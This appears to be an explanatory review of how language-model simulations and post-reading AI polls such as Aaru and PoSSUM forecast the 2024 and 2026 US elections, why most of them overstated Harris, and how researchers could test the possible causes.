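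Polls of people also have errors beyond the margin of error, because some groups rarely respond and some respondents lie. Fink and Koh present this as the main argument for agents, which always answer. But a new interview with a person can reveal a change of opinion that no news story has reported. One of Aaru's agents, simulating a divorced Republican woman in a Colorado suburb, said she had switched to Harris in the last week because of concerns about online privacy. The explanation is coherent, but it isn't evidence that any real Republican in Colorado switched for that reason.

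### Two reported successes in New York

Aaru's reputation before the election rested partly on its prediction of a June 2024 Democratic congressional primary in New York, in which George Latimer beat the incumbent, Jamaal Bowman, by 58.7 to 41.3 percent. Albergotti reports that Aaru's simulation came within 371 votes of the result. The article appeared three months after the primary and names nobody outside the company who checked the prediction.

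371 votes is about half a percentage point in a contest with 75,000 voters. That accuracy is impressive if Aaru chose this race in advance as its test, but much less so if the company ran many simulations and publicized the best one. A forecaster whose errors have a standard deviation of 3 points will land within half a point of the result about one time in eight by luck.

Roytburg also writes that Aaru simulated every voter in the 2025 New York mayoral race, using data such as credit card purchases and food-delivery orders, and came within 2,000 votes of the final count. Roytburg again cites no outside check, and doesn't specify whether the 2,000 votes refer to the winner's total, the margin or something else.

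It isn't clear which election Aaru simulated. Roytburg describes a primary with nearly 2 million voters, but the June primary had about half that many. amNewYork reported that Zohran Mamdani had 432,305 votes, or 43.51 percent of the total, with 96 percent of precincts reporting, which implies about 1 million voters. The November general election had more than 2 million, according to a page titled *Zohran Mamdani will win the 2025 NYC mayoral election* (2025), so the claim probably refers to that election. An error of 2,000 votes would then be about 0.1 percentage points, which would be extraordinarily accurate for any forecasting method. A copy of the prediction dated before the election would make the claim much more credible.

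### Business clients and the 2026 midterms

Aaru now mostly promotes its simulations to businesses. Its best-documented test re-created a survey of 3,600 wealthy investors that the accounting firm EY had conducted. Koh told Roytburg that 82 percent of the people surveyed said they would keep their parents' wealth manager, that 20 to 30 percent actually do, and that the simulation predicted roughly 40 percent. This supports the idea that a simulation can sometimes predict behavior more accurately than people's stated intentions do. But the simulation was not predicting a future event, and choosing a wealth manager after a parent's death is very different from voting in an election a week away.

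Aaru's *How a simulation works* gives more detail about the company's current method. Aaru builds populations from public records and licensed data, such as anonymized transactions and search demand, and models traits jointly to avoid unrealistic combinations, such as classrooms full of retirees. It then trains the model on both individual responses and population totals. The page describes internal tests on withheld data but gives no election results, and it lists bias in the sources as one of the model's remaining limits. By contrast, the methodology note in Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), which Aaru conducted, states that its approach is not subject to bias.

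Aaru does not appear to have published a forecast for the November 2026 midterms, and it has taken down its 2024 forecast page. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republican campaigns used Aaru's simulated voters privately to test ads and gauge opinion of candidates. Only those campaigns can compare the simulations with the results.

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes a public test of a different system, with forecasts for 14 Senate races frozen five weeks before the vote. The researchers created 1,000 personas per state and had OpenAI's GPT-6-sol estimate each persona's probability of voting for each candidate.

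| 14 Senate races, preliminary results | Simulated voters | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the two-party margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average bias toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 | 10 |

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this result. Aaru's system might have done better. The bias toward Republicans is the reverse of what most simulations showed in 2024. This may be because Verasight calibrated its simulated electorate to the 2024 result, which could have carried Trump's support that year into a midterm where voters had moved toward Democrats. The simulation was least accurate for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, whose votes are hard to infer from party loyalty or past behavior.

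## Estimating real people's votes from their social media posts

PoSSUM, an AI poll built by Roberto Cerina of the University of Amsterdam, has GPT-4o read the posts of real people on X (formerly Twitter) and estimate how each will vote. Its last poll before the 2024 election called 50 of 51 states correctly, counting the District of Columbia, and gave Trump a 65 percent chance of winning. It got six of the seven swing states right, compared with at most four for the simulated voters of Yu and colleagues, ElectionSim and Aaru. But most of that accuracy came from 2020 results built into the method. GPT-4o's reading most clearly added a small national shift toward Trump, which happened to be enough to correct most of the states that the 2020 results alone would have gotten wrong.

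### From an X account to a survey response

The method needs people who are active on X now, so the software searches posts from the past seven days. Cerina (2025), in *PoSSUM*, describes two kinds of search. One looks for all the candidates' names in a single query, because separate queries would find too many supporters of minor candidates. The other looks for randomly chosen trending topics, which are more often about sports or celebrities than politics. Cerina gave the two kinds equal weight because people who post about candidates follow politics more closely than most voters do.

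Many accounts are useless for a poll, so the software drops people it has surveyed recently and people with no location in their profile. GPT-4o then judges, usually from the profile and a single post, whether the account belongs to a real person and which state that person lives in. It also makes a first guess at the user's sex, age, race, household income and 2020 vote, which the software checks against quotas. In one example, the quota is six for White women aged 45 to 54 who voted for Biden and have a household income of $75,000 to $100,000, so the software would reject a seventh.

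The software then downloads 20 more posts for each remaining user, or 40 for those found through trending topics, who may go weeks without mentioning politics. GPT-4o receives the posts and profile along with survey questions and fixed answer choices. It must write an explanation before choosing each answer, so that the reasoning can influence the choice instead of justifying it afterward. It also rates how speculative each answer is on a scale from 0 to 100.

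Cerina only asks GPT-4o which category fits the user best, rather than asking it to play the user, as studies of role-played voters do. He calls this approach neutral annotation. If a nurse in Phoenix posts mostly about her shifts but once mentions regretting her vote for Biden, GPT-4o can take that regret into account.

Small changes in wording can change the inferred vote, so GPT-4o infers each user's vote with four prompts. One gives a standard list of candidates, and another lists only those on the ballot in the user's state. A third adds the state's 2020 results. The fourth asks for the vote together with the user's demographics. The software takes the most common answer and breaks ties at random.

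### Reweighting the answers

The quotas don't make the sample representative, partly because the software can't fill all of them. PoSSUM therefore uses post-stratification. If $w_c$ is the number of adults in group $c$ and $\pi_{cj}$ is the share of that group choosing option $j$, the estimate for the whole state is

$$\pi_j = \frac{\sum_c w_c\,\pi_{cj}}{\sum_c w_c}$$

Here is an invented state with only three groups. People not labeled as Harris or Trump voters stay home.

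| 2020 vote | Share of X sample | Share of adults | Labeled Harris | Labeled Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | 50% | 33% | 86% | 4% |
| Trump | 30% | 32% | 2% | 90% |
| Did not vote | 20% | 35% | 10% | 14% |

In the raw sample, 45.6 percent choose Harris and 31.8 percent choose Trump, which gives her 59 percent of the two-party vote. When the groups are reweighted to their shares of adults, with the labels unchanged, 32.5 percent choose Harris and 35.0 percent choose Trump, and her two-party share falls to 48 percent.

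PoSSUM groups people by state, sex, age, race, income and 2020 vote, which makes tens of thousands of combinations. The final poll had 1,054 users, or about 20 per state, so most groups had no users in the sample. Multilevel regression produces estimates for these groups by measuring how much each trait matters and using data from similar people and places. An estimate for Wyoming, which might have one or two users in the sample, depends mostly on people with similar traits elsewhere, on neighboring states and on Wyoming's own 2020 result.

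This borrowing also pulls unusual states toward the average, so the model tends to underestimate Trump's lead in the most Republican states and Harris's lead in the most Democratic ones. To reduce this problem, Cerina added a term that lets the effect of a person's 2020 vote vary with the state's 2020 result, but the problem remained.

### Five polls during the campaign

Cerina ran five polls between August 15 and October 26, 2024, with 4,982 responses in total, and published them on GitHub and X. Cerina and Duch (2024) presented the first two in *The 2024 US Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll*, which went online three weeks before the election. Trump led by 47 to 46 percent in the August poll, and Harris led by 48 to 47 in the September poll, after the debate between the two candidates.

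The final poll ran from October 17 to 26. Nevada was the only state it got wrong, so its calls imply 306 electoral votes for Trump and 232 for Harris. The forecast of a 65 percent chance of a Trump win has a Brier score of 0.12, compared with 0.25 for a coin flip, though a single election is very little evidence of good calibration. The poll's estimated change since 2020 implies that Harris would win the popular vote by about 2 points, but she lost it by 1.5.

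Cerina measures errors in the Republican margin over the Democrat, which are about twice as large as errors in one candidate's share. Across all states, the typical error (root mean square) was 7.3 points, with an average skew of 2.6 points toward Harris. Only 61 percent of the actual margins fell inside the poll's 90 percent intervals, so the intervals were much too narrow. In the swing states, the error was about 3 points, the skew was 1.2 points, and only Arizona's margin fell outside its interval. Overly narrow intervals in safe states have little effect on the estimated chance of winning the presidency, because the winners of those states are not in doubt.

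PoSSUM was about as accurate as ordinary polling. Cerina compared it with the latest state polls from 137 pollsters, in the states each had covered. PoSSUM's typical error was 3.3 points lower than CNN's and 1.1 lower than YouGov's, but 1.4 points higher than Emerson's and 2.2 higher than AtlasIntel's. It also leaned less toward Harris than the top-rated pollsters did. Cerina argues that the comparison favors the pollsters because they choose where to poll. However, the timing favors PoSSUM, because a pollster's latest survey of a state could date from as early as July 25, three months before PoSSUM's last poll ended.

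### How much came from the 2020 results?

PoSSUM uses information about the 2020 election at nearly every step. The quotas include the 2020 vote, and one of the four prompts gives the state's 2020 results. The regression uses each person's inferred 2020 vote and each state's actual 2020 result. The population table used for reweighting also matches the official 2020 result in every state. If GPT-4o had labeled every user as repeating their 2020 choice, the method would have come close to reproducing the 2020 map, which matches the 2024 winners in 45 of 51 states (counting D.C.).

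The next table compares PoSSUM with simply copying each state's 2020 margin. The figures for the copy are approximate and use the official results.

| | 2020 margins copied | PoSSUM, final poll |
|---|---|---|
| States called correctly | 45 of 51 | 50 of 51 |
| Typical error in the margin, all states | 5.0 points | 7.3 points |
| Skew toward Harris, all states | 4.4 points | 2.6 points |
| Swing states called correctly | 1 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
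| Typical error in the margin, swing states | 3.8 points | 3 points |
| Skew toward Harris, swing states | 3.5 points | 1.2 points |

PoSSUM had less skew and predicted the winner correctly in five more states, but its margins were further off across the country. Even in the swing states, its typical error was about 3 points, about the same as if it had predicted an exact tie in each one. Its ranking of the seven swing states from most to least Republican was negatively correlated with the actual ranking, so there is no sign that it detected the differences between them.

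The five extra states are less impressive than they look because they all moved in the same direction. Adding any uniform shift toward Trump of between 2.8 and 7.1 points to the 2020 margins predicts all 51 contests correctly. Adding the national shift that PoSSUM estimated, 2.5 points, also gets 50 of 51 right, but misses Michigan instead of Nevada. A forecaster with the 2020 results could therefore have predicted every state from one national poll, provided it showed anything from a 1.6-point Harris lead to a 2.6-point Trump lead.

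Still, PoSSUM produced most of that number without using any 2024 polls. Its population table starts from the 2020 result, so a shift toward Trump has to come mainly from labels that show more people switching to Trump than to Harris, or more Democrats staying home.

It is less clear why the labels shifted. They may reflect real changes of mind expressed in the posts. The 2023 polls in GPT-4o's training data may also have biased it toward predicting a closer race before it processed any posts. Or Biden voters who had turned to Trump may have been especially active on X, and reweighting by 2020 vote can't correct for that. The model's prior bias seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when Bradshaw and colleagues prompted GPT-4o for vote shares directly, its estimates gave Harris 303 electoral votes, the same number as the 2020 map would have.

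Some of the shift may have come from mistakes. In a model fitted to all five polls, PoSSUM overestimated support for two minor candidates, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. by 3.6 points and Cornel West by 3. Kennedy had endorsed Trump in August but stayed on many ballots, and GPT-4o's training data ended when he was still polling well. Cerina notes that West appeals mostly to Democrats, so overestimating him had the same effect as lowering Democratic turnout. The model correctly predicted that Trump would win Wisconsin, but possibly in part because GPT-4o assigned too many of Harris's voters to West. It put Trump's lead there between 1 and 6.6 points, and he won by less than a point.

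### Did PoSSUM detect change among groups of voters?

Estimated changes since 2020 test GPT-4o's contribution better than state winners do, because copying the 2020 result always predicts no change. Cerina compared PoSSUM's estimates for 13 overlapping groups with the average of other polls from the same period. Official results don't break down votes by age or race, so only the national figure below is compared with an actual election result.

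| Change in margin toward Trump since 2020 | PoSSUM | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| All voters | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| Black | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| Hispanic | 1.1 | 18.9 |
| Ages 18–25 | 1.9 | 21.4 |
| Ages 25–34 | 8.2 | 11.8 |
| Ages 65 and over | 0.0 | −3.0 |
| College graduates | 3.5 | 13.5 |

PoSSUM correctly predicted which way 12 of the 13 groups moved, missing only people 65 and over. Cerina calls this strong evidence that the method learned something new. But 12 of the groups moved toward Trump, so assuming that every group did would have given the same score.

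The sizes of the changes are more informative. PoSSUM's average error across the 13 groups was 5.1 points, compared with 7.8 points for assuming no change and 6.4 for applying PoSSUM's own national shift of 2.5 points to every group. So the labels seem to contain some information about particular groups, beyond the national shift. Most of the improvement comes from Black voters and people aged 25 to 34. YouGov, a conventional online pollster, estimated almost no change among Black voters but came much closer than PoSSUM on Hispanic voters.

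The benchmark is also imperfect because its 2020 figures come from PoSSUM's population table and its 2024 figures come from other organizations' polls. Differences in how these sources classify people can look like changes in opinion. For example, few pollsters report results for ages 18 to 25, and many of the polls used for that age group include older people.

Cerina also tested whether PoSSUM's estimates rose and fell with the polling average during the campaign. Five polls of about 1,000 people were too few to tell, and YouGov's results did no better on the same test. UMass' *Can Public Support for US Presidential Candidates Be Accurately Estimated* (2024) tried to follow the campaign by correcting the bias in informal polls that users post on X. It reports that Harris's support rose after the September debate in all four series it compared, but describes the method's value for forecasting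 as unproven.

### Reading posts or guessing?

Even if the labels contain new information, it may not have come from the posts. For 2,814 of the 4,982 users (56 percent), at least one label that the regression needed had a speculation rating above 80, which the prompt defines as a guess based on almost no information from the account.

Cerina removed these users and found that the state estimates became much worse. He concludes that the guesses contain useful knowledge from GPT-4o's training, which helps correct for the kinds of people who post on X. He acknowledges that part of the decline must be due to sample size, since the final poll shrank to 377 users. But he argues that if the guesses were only noise, including them would have hurt accuracy.

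That argument shows at most that the guesses contain information, and that information could be old. Suppose GPT-4o guesses that someone voted for Trump in 2020 and will therefore do so again. Adding that record strengthens the regression's link between past and present votes, which moves each state's estimate closer to its 2020 result. The estimates for safe states would improve even if GPT-4o's guesses contained no new information about 2024.

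An earlier test on the 2020 election gives better evidence that the posts matter. Cerina and Duch (2025), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo label users who had mentioned Trump or Biden. The typical error in a state's margin was 6 points with ten posts each from 4,459 users, and 10 points with as few as five posts each from 30,154 users. The model's training data included the 2020 result in both runs, so memory alone can't easily explain the difference. However, the samples contained different users, so the number of posts wasn't the only thing that changed.

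Cerina and Duch also paid people to label mostly the same accounts as in the ten-post run, and the typical error with those labels was 11 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo wasn't necessarily better at reading posts, because its training data included the 2020 result, which wasn't yet known when the workers did their labeling.

Applying the true national shift since 2016 to every state gave an error of 3 points, half that of the best AI poll. This baseline isn't available before an election, but it helps isolate what a poll captures about individual states. The ten-post run explained 22 percent of the differences between states in the shift in Democratic support, and a little over 40 percent for Republican support. The uniform shift explains none by design, while FiveThirtyEight's forecast explained just over 60 percent for both parties. Cerina did not report the same measure for 2024, when the result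 couldn't have been in GPT-4o's training data and a good score would have been stronger evidence.

The most direct test of whether the posts improve the forecast would be to withhold them, giving GPT-4o only each user's demographics and 2020 vote and keeping the rest of the method the same. Cerina acknowledges that simple demographic prompts might have produced comparable results. He also suggests matching people's survey answers with their accounts to measure how often the labels are right, which would help with future elections too.

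### Mislabeled people

Post-stratification corrects for groups that are underrepresented in the sample, but it relies on the labels to identify their members. Cerina suspects that GPT-4o labeled some right-leaning Hispanic users as White, partly because it associates minorities with not supporting Republicans. Suppose 45 of 100 Hispanic users support Trump and GPT-4o labels 15 of those 45 as White. Of the 85 still labeled Hispanic, 30 support Trump, or about 35 percent. The reweighting then applies 35 percent instead of 45 percent to the whole Hispanic population, which causes the largest errors in states like Nevada and Arizona.

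The 2020 test found other distortions, though with an older model. When GPT-3.5 Turbo and the human workers both labeled someone as a Biden or Trump voter, they chose the same candidate 97 percent of the time. But of the 354 users whom the workers thought would not vote, the model agreed about only 71. It also placed far more people than the workers did in households earning over $100,000, enough to move 590 users in a sample of 1,000. Neither set of labels is known to be correct, since nobody asked the users.

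For 2024, Cerina used income instead of education in the quotas and the regression, because GPT-4o seemed to exaggerate the link between lacking a degree and supporting Trump. He regrets not comparing the two options more carefully.

### Refusals, privacy and later use

Cerina used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o for all five polls because newer versions refused the task too often. He attributes the refusals to training that makes them treat some inputs as high-risk. Nobody can now repeat the polls exactly, because OpenAI has changed GPT-4o in undocumented ways and newer models' training data may include the 2024 result.

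A refusal is understandable because the task is to infer the race, income and vote of an identifiable person who never agreed to take part. Mainz, Sønderholm and Uhrenfeldt (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and the secret ballot*, argue that such inferences make the secret ballot much less effective at protecting people from punishment for how they vote. *The democratic ethics of artificially intelligent polling* (2025), which Cerina co-wrote, considers objections about privacy and manipulation but concludes that the predictive power of AI polls could be good for democracy. Publishing only state totals reduces the risk to individuals, but the pollster still has to create a record that links each account to a predicted vote.

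The method also depends on a single platform, X, which about 22 percent of Americans use. PoSSUM had trouble finding enough of the youngest and oldest voters there, and Cerina suggests adding TikTok and Facebook. Access to X's data was free in 2020, but by 2024 it cost around $200 for a poll of about 1,000 users. That is still very cheap for a poll, but it excludes the cost of running GPT-4o.

The latest publication on the method, *Artificially intelligent opinion polling* (Cerina and Duch, 2026), reports a test on the 2020 election and appeared in *Royal Society Open Science* in March 2026. Cerina and Duch do not appear to have released a PoSSUM poll of the 2026 midterms. A new poll would have to deal with many more accounts run by AI, whose posts are increasingly hard to distinguish from a person's. Cerina and Duch think better bot detection might solve this, but they make no strong claims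 about whether the method will remain viable.

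## Why most of the errors favored Harris

Most of the forecasts and simulations overestimated Harris's support, by between about 1 point and more than 20. In the table, a plus sign means a prediction was too high for her. The study by Yu and colleagues has two rows because its result depended heavily on the prompt.

| Case | Request | Model | Error in her two-party share (points) | Error in her favorability (points) | Her electoral votes (actual: 226) | Stability of the answer |
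|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potter and colleagues | The model's own vote | 18 models | – | – | – | Nearly always the Democrat |
| Cen and colleagues | Exit-poll answers | GPT-4o | – | – | – | Implied winner changed with the topic |
| Parikh and colleagues | Favorability | Nine configurations | – | +13 (median) | – | Often identical for days |
| Bradshaw and colleagues | State vote shares | GPT-4o | – | – | 303 | Unknown |
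| Yu and colleagues | Simulated voters, demographics only | GPT-4o | +21.4 | – | – | Very sensitive to the prompt |
| Yu and colleagues | Simulated voters, inferred ideology | GPT-4o | +3.0 | – | 301 | Very sensitive to the prompt |
| ElectionSim, archived run | Simulated voters based on Twitter users | GPT-4o-mini | +2.3 | – | 271 | Another run disagreed on Wisconsin |
| Li and colleagues | Simulated voters written by a model | Llama 3.1 70B | – | – | Every simulated state | Moved left as detail increased |
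| Aaru | Simulated voters who read the news | Undisclosed | +2.9 (September) | – | 276 (November) | Unknown |
| PoSSUM | Votes inferred from posts | GPT-4o | +1.3 | – | 232 | Took the most common of four answers |

Aaru's and PoSSUM's errors were originally errors in the margin between the candidates, so the table halves them. The share errors cover 11 competitive states for Yu and colleagues, the whole country for Aaru, and the average state for ElectionSim and PoSSUM. The electoral votes for Aaru and for Yu and colleagues assume that Harris otherwise won only the states she actually won.

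### How far the polls missed

Ordinary polls also erred in Harris's favor. *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), a report by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), compared polls from the last two weeks of the campaign with the results. It found that national polls overstated Harris's margin by an average of 2.5 points, swing-state polls by 2.0 and polls in other states by 3.6. The next table converts these errors to vote share and adds two forecasts that anyone could have made without a poll or a model.

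| Forecast | Error in Harris's two-party share (points) |
|---|---|
| An exact tie nationally | +0.8 |
| Average swing-state poll | +1.0 |
| Average national poll | +1.3 |
| Average poll in other states | +1.8 |
| Biden's 2020 national share, repeated | +3.0 |

Naming Harris as the winner wasn't unusual either. AAPOR calls 2024 a good year for polling, with the smallest state-level errors in a presidential race since 1944. But the race was so close that small errors often put the wrong candidate ahead. Silver Bulletin's *So, how did the polls do in 2024?* reports that presidential general-election polls had the eventual winner ahead only 63 percent of the time, their worst rate since 1998.

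In *Post-2024 U.S. Presidential Election Analysis of Election and Poll Data*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) averaged the final week's polls in each of the 44 states that had any. The averages wrongly showed Harris winning Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. If the other six states and the District of Columbia went to their actual winners, she would have had 270 electoral votes.

An error of up to about 3 points in vote share therefore needs no explanation specific to language models. The errors of PoSSUM, Aaru and ElectionSim's archived run fall within that range, as does the average error of Yu and colleagues' best prompt, though that average includes a 17-point miss in Nevada. In the swing states, PoSSUM's skew was 1.2 points of margin, compared with 2.0 for the average poll.

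The errors that need a special explanation are much larger. GPT-4o overestimated Harris by more than 20 points with Yu and colleagues' first two prompts, and DeepSeek-V3 overestimated her by almost 15 points even with the third. Simulations with Li and colleagues' most detailed personas predicted that she would win Wyoming. The favorability error also needs a special explanation if it was as large as Parikh and colleagues report.

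### Errors learned from polls and news

A model that relied on uncorrected polls would have repeated their errors. According to AAPOR, state polls overstated the Democrat's margin by 3.3 points in 2016 and 4.0 in 2020. Zheng and colleagues show that this error persisted in 2024. A correction trained on the polling errors of the two earlier elections would have called all 44 polled states correctly, although they ran the analysis after the election. Polls in the training text could therefore plausibly add about 2 points to a model's estimate of a Democrat's vote share. That matters for a forecast like Aaru's, whose agents read election news, but it is only a tenth of GPT-4o's error when it was given only demographics.

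For favorability, copying CNN's polls would have caused an error in the opposite direction, since they put Harris below the final exit poll.

Models and pollsters seem to have made some of the same mistakes about Hispanic voters and turnout. AAPOR found that polls overstated Harris's support among Hispanic voters and varied widely, with some showing her ahead by 25 points and others showing her behind. PoSSUM, Aaru, ElectionSim, and Yu and colleagues all predicted that she would win Nevada, where many voters are Hispanic. Turnout rose in counties that had backed Trump in 2020 and fell in counties that had backed Biden, but most pollsters assumed an electorate distributed much as in 2020. ElectionSim made a similar assumption by keeping the 2020 mix of parties and ideologies.

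Researchers could measure how much polls affect a forecast by giving a search-connected model the same news archive twice, with every poll in the second copy shifted 4 points toward Trump. If the forecast margin moved by 4 points, the forecast would be little more than a poll average. If it barely moved, errors in the retrieved polls couldn't explain much of the skew toward Harris.

### Old information about a new candidate

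Parikh and colleagues suggest that models did worse on Harris than on Trump because the training text contained much less about her as a presidential candidate. The models also differed from one another much more on Harris than on Trump, which fits this explanation.

CNN put Harris's favorability at only 32 percent among registered voters in June 2024, before she entered the race. If earlier polls were similar, they don't explain why the errors favored Harris, because a model relying on them should have produced estimates that were too low. To produce estimates that were too high, it would have to rely on something more favorable, such as information about typical Democratic nominees.

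A shortage of text about Harris also can't explain why the models leaned toward other Democrats. Li and colleagues' personas moved left in simulations of 2016 and 2020. In Bradshaw and colleagues' invented match-ups, GPT-4o strongly favored other Democrats, except when Trump was the Republican in 2016. In Yu and colleagues' simulation of 2020, the demographics-only prompt was 22.8 points too favorable to Biden, about whom there was plenty of text.

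Outdated information explains some of the smaller errors better than missing information does. A forecast that repeated the 2020 result would have been off by 3 points toward Harris and, state by state, would have given her 303 electoral votes, the same number that Bradshaw and colleagues forecast. There is also direct evidence that GPT-4o hadn't fully adjusted to the new race. When Bradshaw and colleagues asked it to vote as a Catholic or a Michigander, in a prompt that named only Harris and Trump, it still gave some probability to "Biden".

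If old results are the cause, the skew should change direction when the last known winner changes. Two studies offer some evidence of this. In Yu and colleagues' tests on survey respondents, GPT-4o overestimated the winner in both 2016 and 2020 with the first two prompts. Verasight's simulated voters for the 2026 Senate races, calibrated to the 2024 result, leaned toward Republicans, though that skew may reflect the calibration more than the model. Li and colleagues' personas moved left in 2016, which doesn't fit the pattern.

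The dataset that Parikh and colleagues used also contains daily predictions of Biden's favorability, which makes it easy to test whether the models erred mainly because they had little data on Harris. Biden had been president for more than three years, so the models had plenty of text about him. If they overestimated his favorability as much as hers, sparse data on Harris was not the main problem.

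### Groups that vote as one

The tendency of simulated voters to vote with the majority of their group can turn a small lean into a huge one. Suppose a model's estimate for a group is that a fraction $p$ supports Harris, but its simulated voters choose her at the exaggerated rate

$$q = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

When $k$ is 1, the simulated group matches the estimate. As $k$ grows, the group approaches a unanimous vote for its majority candidate. The example below shows what happens to three groups when the model overestimates Harris's support in each by 3 points.

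| Actual support | Model's estimate | Simulated support, $k=3$ | Simulated support, $k=7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 50% | 53% | 59% | 70% |
| 70% | 73% | 95% | nearly 100% |

If the model exaggerates, a 3-point error in the evenly divided group becomes a 20-point error. So a 20-point miss might come from a lean in what the model learned about the electorate that is hardly larger than a pollster's.

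Exaggeration can favor either party, though, as the first row shows. It should have made Republican states look more Republican, but the estimates from Yu and colleagues' demographics-only prompt leaned toward Democrats in all 11 competitive states in 2024, including Texas and Florida. The 2020 estimates did so even in Alabama and South Carolina. Something else must have pushed the estimates toward Democrats, and exaggeration could then have magnified the error.

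Missing information about party probably doesn't fully explain that shift. AAPOR reweighted the raw data that pollsters had shared, which overstated Democratic margins by an average of 8.6 points before weighting. Weighting by demographics alone reduced this to 5.5 points, and adding the 2020 vote reduced it to 3.4, although the last figure comes from a smaller set of polls. A 5.5-point error in the margin is less than 3 points in vote share, and that was the error when real people's answers were weighted by demographics alone. GPT-4o's error was more than seven times as large, so most of it came from the simulated answers.

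Researchers could test whether exaggeration caused the skew by asking the model for each persona's probability of voting for Harris, instead of a single choice, and averaging the probabilities. If GPT-4o's skew fell from 21 points to 4, exaggeration would account for most of it. The 2026 rerun of ElectionSim used probabilities, but it also gave the model party labels, so its results can't isolate the effect of exaggeration.

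### Left-leaning training text

The explanation researchers mention most often is left-leaning training text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of open-source models and classified its political leaning. Every dataset contained more left-leaning than right-leaning material. The stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' answers, and most base models showed this correlation before any tuning.

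This would explain why models from different companies leaned the same way, since they learn from much of the same text. It could also explain why the lean extended to other Democrats and other years.

Left-leaning text doesn't necessarily produce a wrong forecast. A newspaper could endorse Harris and still accurately report that Trump was ahead in Arizona. A model trained on that newspaper would learn both the opinions and the poll numbers. The opinions seem more likely to affect the model when it invents a person or speaks as one, and the poll numbers when it forecasts a vote share. This roughly fits the cases, since the largest vote errors came from role-play with few facts about the voter. The exception is the favorability predictions, which were direct forecasts but still had large errors.

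Yu and colleagues' test on the 2016 election is harder to reconcile with this explanation. With the first prompt, GPT-4o erred by more than 15 points toward Trump, which left-leaning text can't cause. Such text also can't explain on its own why the same model's skew for 2024 fell from 26 points to 3 when only the prompt changed. At most, it creates a tendency whose effect depends on the prompt.

A correlation between data and answers also doesn't show how much the text would have to change to alter a forecast. To find out, researchers could train two small models on the same material, except that one corpus would have equal amounts of left- and right-leaning political text. They would then tune both models identically and have them simulate the same voters. This is expensive but feasible for models of a few billion parameters.

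### Tuning after pretraining

In Potter and colleagues' mock election, two of three tuned models chose Biden more often than their base versions did. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) likewise reports that conversational models often lean further left than their base models. It adds that this could happen without anyone intending it, because the people who rate answers during tuning may apply the norms of their own culture or choose the answers they think their employer wants.

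The same paper raises a good objection to such comparisons. Base models often ignore the question or produce incoherent text, which can hide a political lean. Suppose a base model follows the instructions only 40 percent of the time, choosing the Democrat in 90 percent of those cases, and otherwise picks at random. It would choose the Democrat 66 percent of the time. Tuning that only taught it to follow instructions would raise the figure to 90 percent without changing its lean.

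Experiments from 2026 gave conflicting results on which stage of training matters more. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) concludes that bias about international conflicts enters after pretraining, and that the language of the prompt can amplify it. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) followed one open model, Olmo-3-7B, through its training. Total bias, by the paper's measure, was 35.8 percent after fine-tuning on example answers, 46.2 percent after training on preferences between answers, and 51.5 percent after reinforcement learning. The growth came from what the paper calls shallow bias, while deep bias stayed close to its pretrained level.

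These results are compatible with Ceron and colleagues' if models acquire a lean in pretraining and tuning makes it stronger or more consistent. This seems the most likely explanation for the models' stated preferences. It is less certain for election forecasts, because geopolitical and partisan bias may have different causes, and the Olmo percentages measure the amount of bias but not which party it favors.

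Among the 2024 cases, tuning best explains the near-unanimous votes in Potter and colleagues' mock election. It may also have contributed to the cheerful, community-minded personas in Li and colleagues' study, since developers train chatbots to be pleasant. No single company's tuning can be responsible, because Li and colleagues tested models with different kinds of tuning, as well as Qwen and Mistral models from outside the United States, and describe the bias as universal. The only model that leaned right was Yi-34B, which they discuss separately.

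Safeguards against political answers are a weaker explanation. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the safeguards might have pushed models toward predictions that seemed more socially acceptable, but report no test of this. Refusals changed which models contributed to the averages, though not enough to reverse the favorability finding.

The best test would use an open model with every training stage available, such as Olmo. Researchers could have the model from each stage complete the same sentence from a news report, such as "In Pennsylvania, Harris received", with a number. Base models are good at completing text, so this would largely avoid ignored instructions, and it would measure the lean in the model's forecasts rather than in its preferences.

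### Attempts to remove the lean

Telling a model to be fair doesn't seem to help much. Li and colleagues tried several prompts that encouraged neutrality and discouraged stereotypes, and found no substantial difference. Bradshaw and colleagues described GPT-4o as impartial in their prompt, but the model still favored Democrats in the swing states.

Potter and colleagues tried representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity while it produces an answer. They consider it a promising way to reduce political leaning but question whether neutrality is the right goal.

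Developers seem to have been better at stopping models from stating a preference than at making their ordinary answers even-handed. By 2026, leading models abstained from a mock presidential vote when Opper gave them the option. But most models had chosen Harris in an earlier vote in which Opper did not let them abstain, and Phan and colleagues found that recent models framed left- and right-coded subjects unevenly.

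None of this shows whether forecasts have become less skewed. Rerunning the 2024 prompts on a 2026 model wouldn't show it either, because the model's training data probably includes the result. Researchers would need to give older and newer models the same prompts about elections held after all the models' training cutoffs.

### A skewed picture or a preference?

Parikh and colleagues caution that their study measures what models predict about the public, not what the models prefer. A model could overestimate Harris's popularity because its training text overstated it. This would explain the errors as mistakes about public opinion, without requiring any preference for Harris.

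Several results are inconsistent with a preference that always pushed predictions in the same direction. A model whose preference for Harris affected its forecasts should also underestimate Trump's favorability, but the errors in those estimates were small and changed direction depending on the poll. GPT-4o chose Harris when answering as itself, but its simulated voters mostly leaned Republican in *FlockVote* and in Yu and colleagues' 2016 test.

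They don't rule out a weaker influence. Preferences and forecasts could come from the same left-leaning text and so tend to agree without either causing the other. Or a preference might matter only when a model has few facts, as it did with demographics-only personas and perhaps with Harris's favorability.

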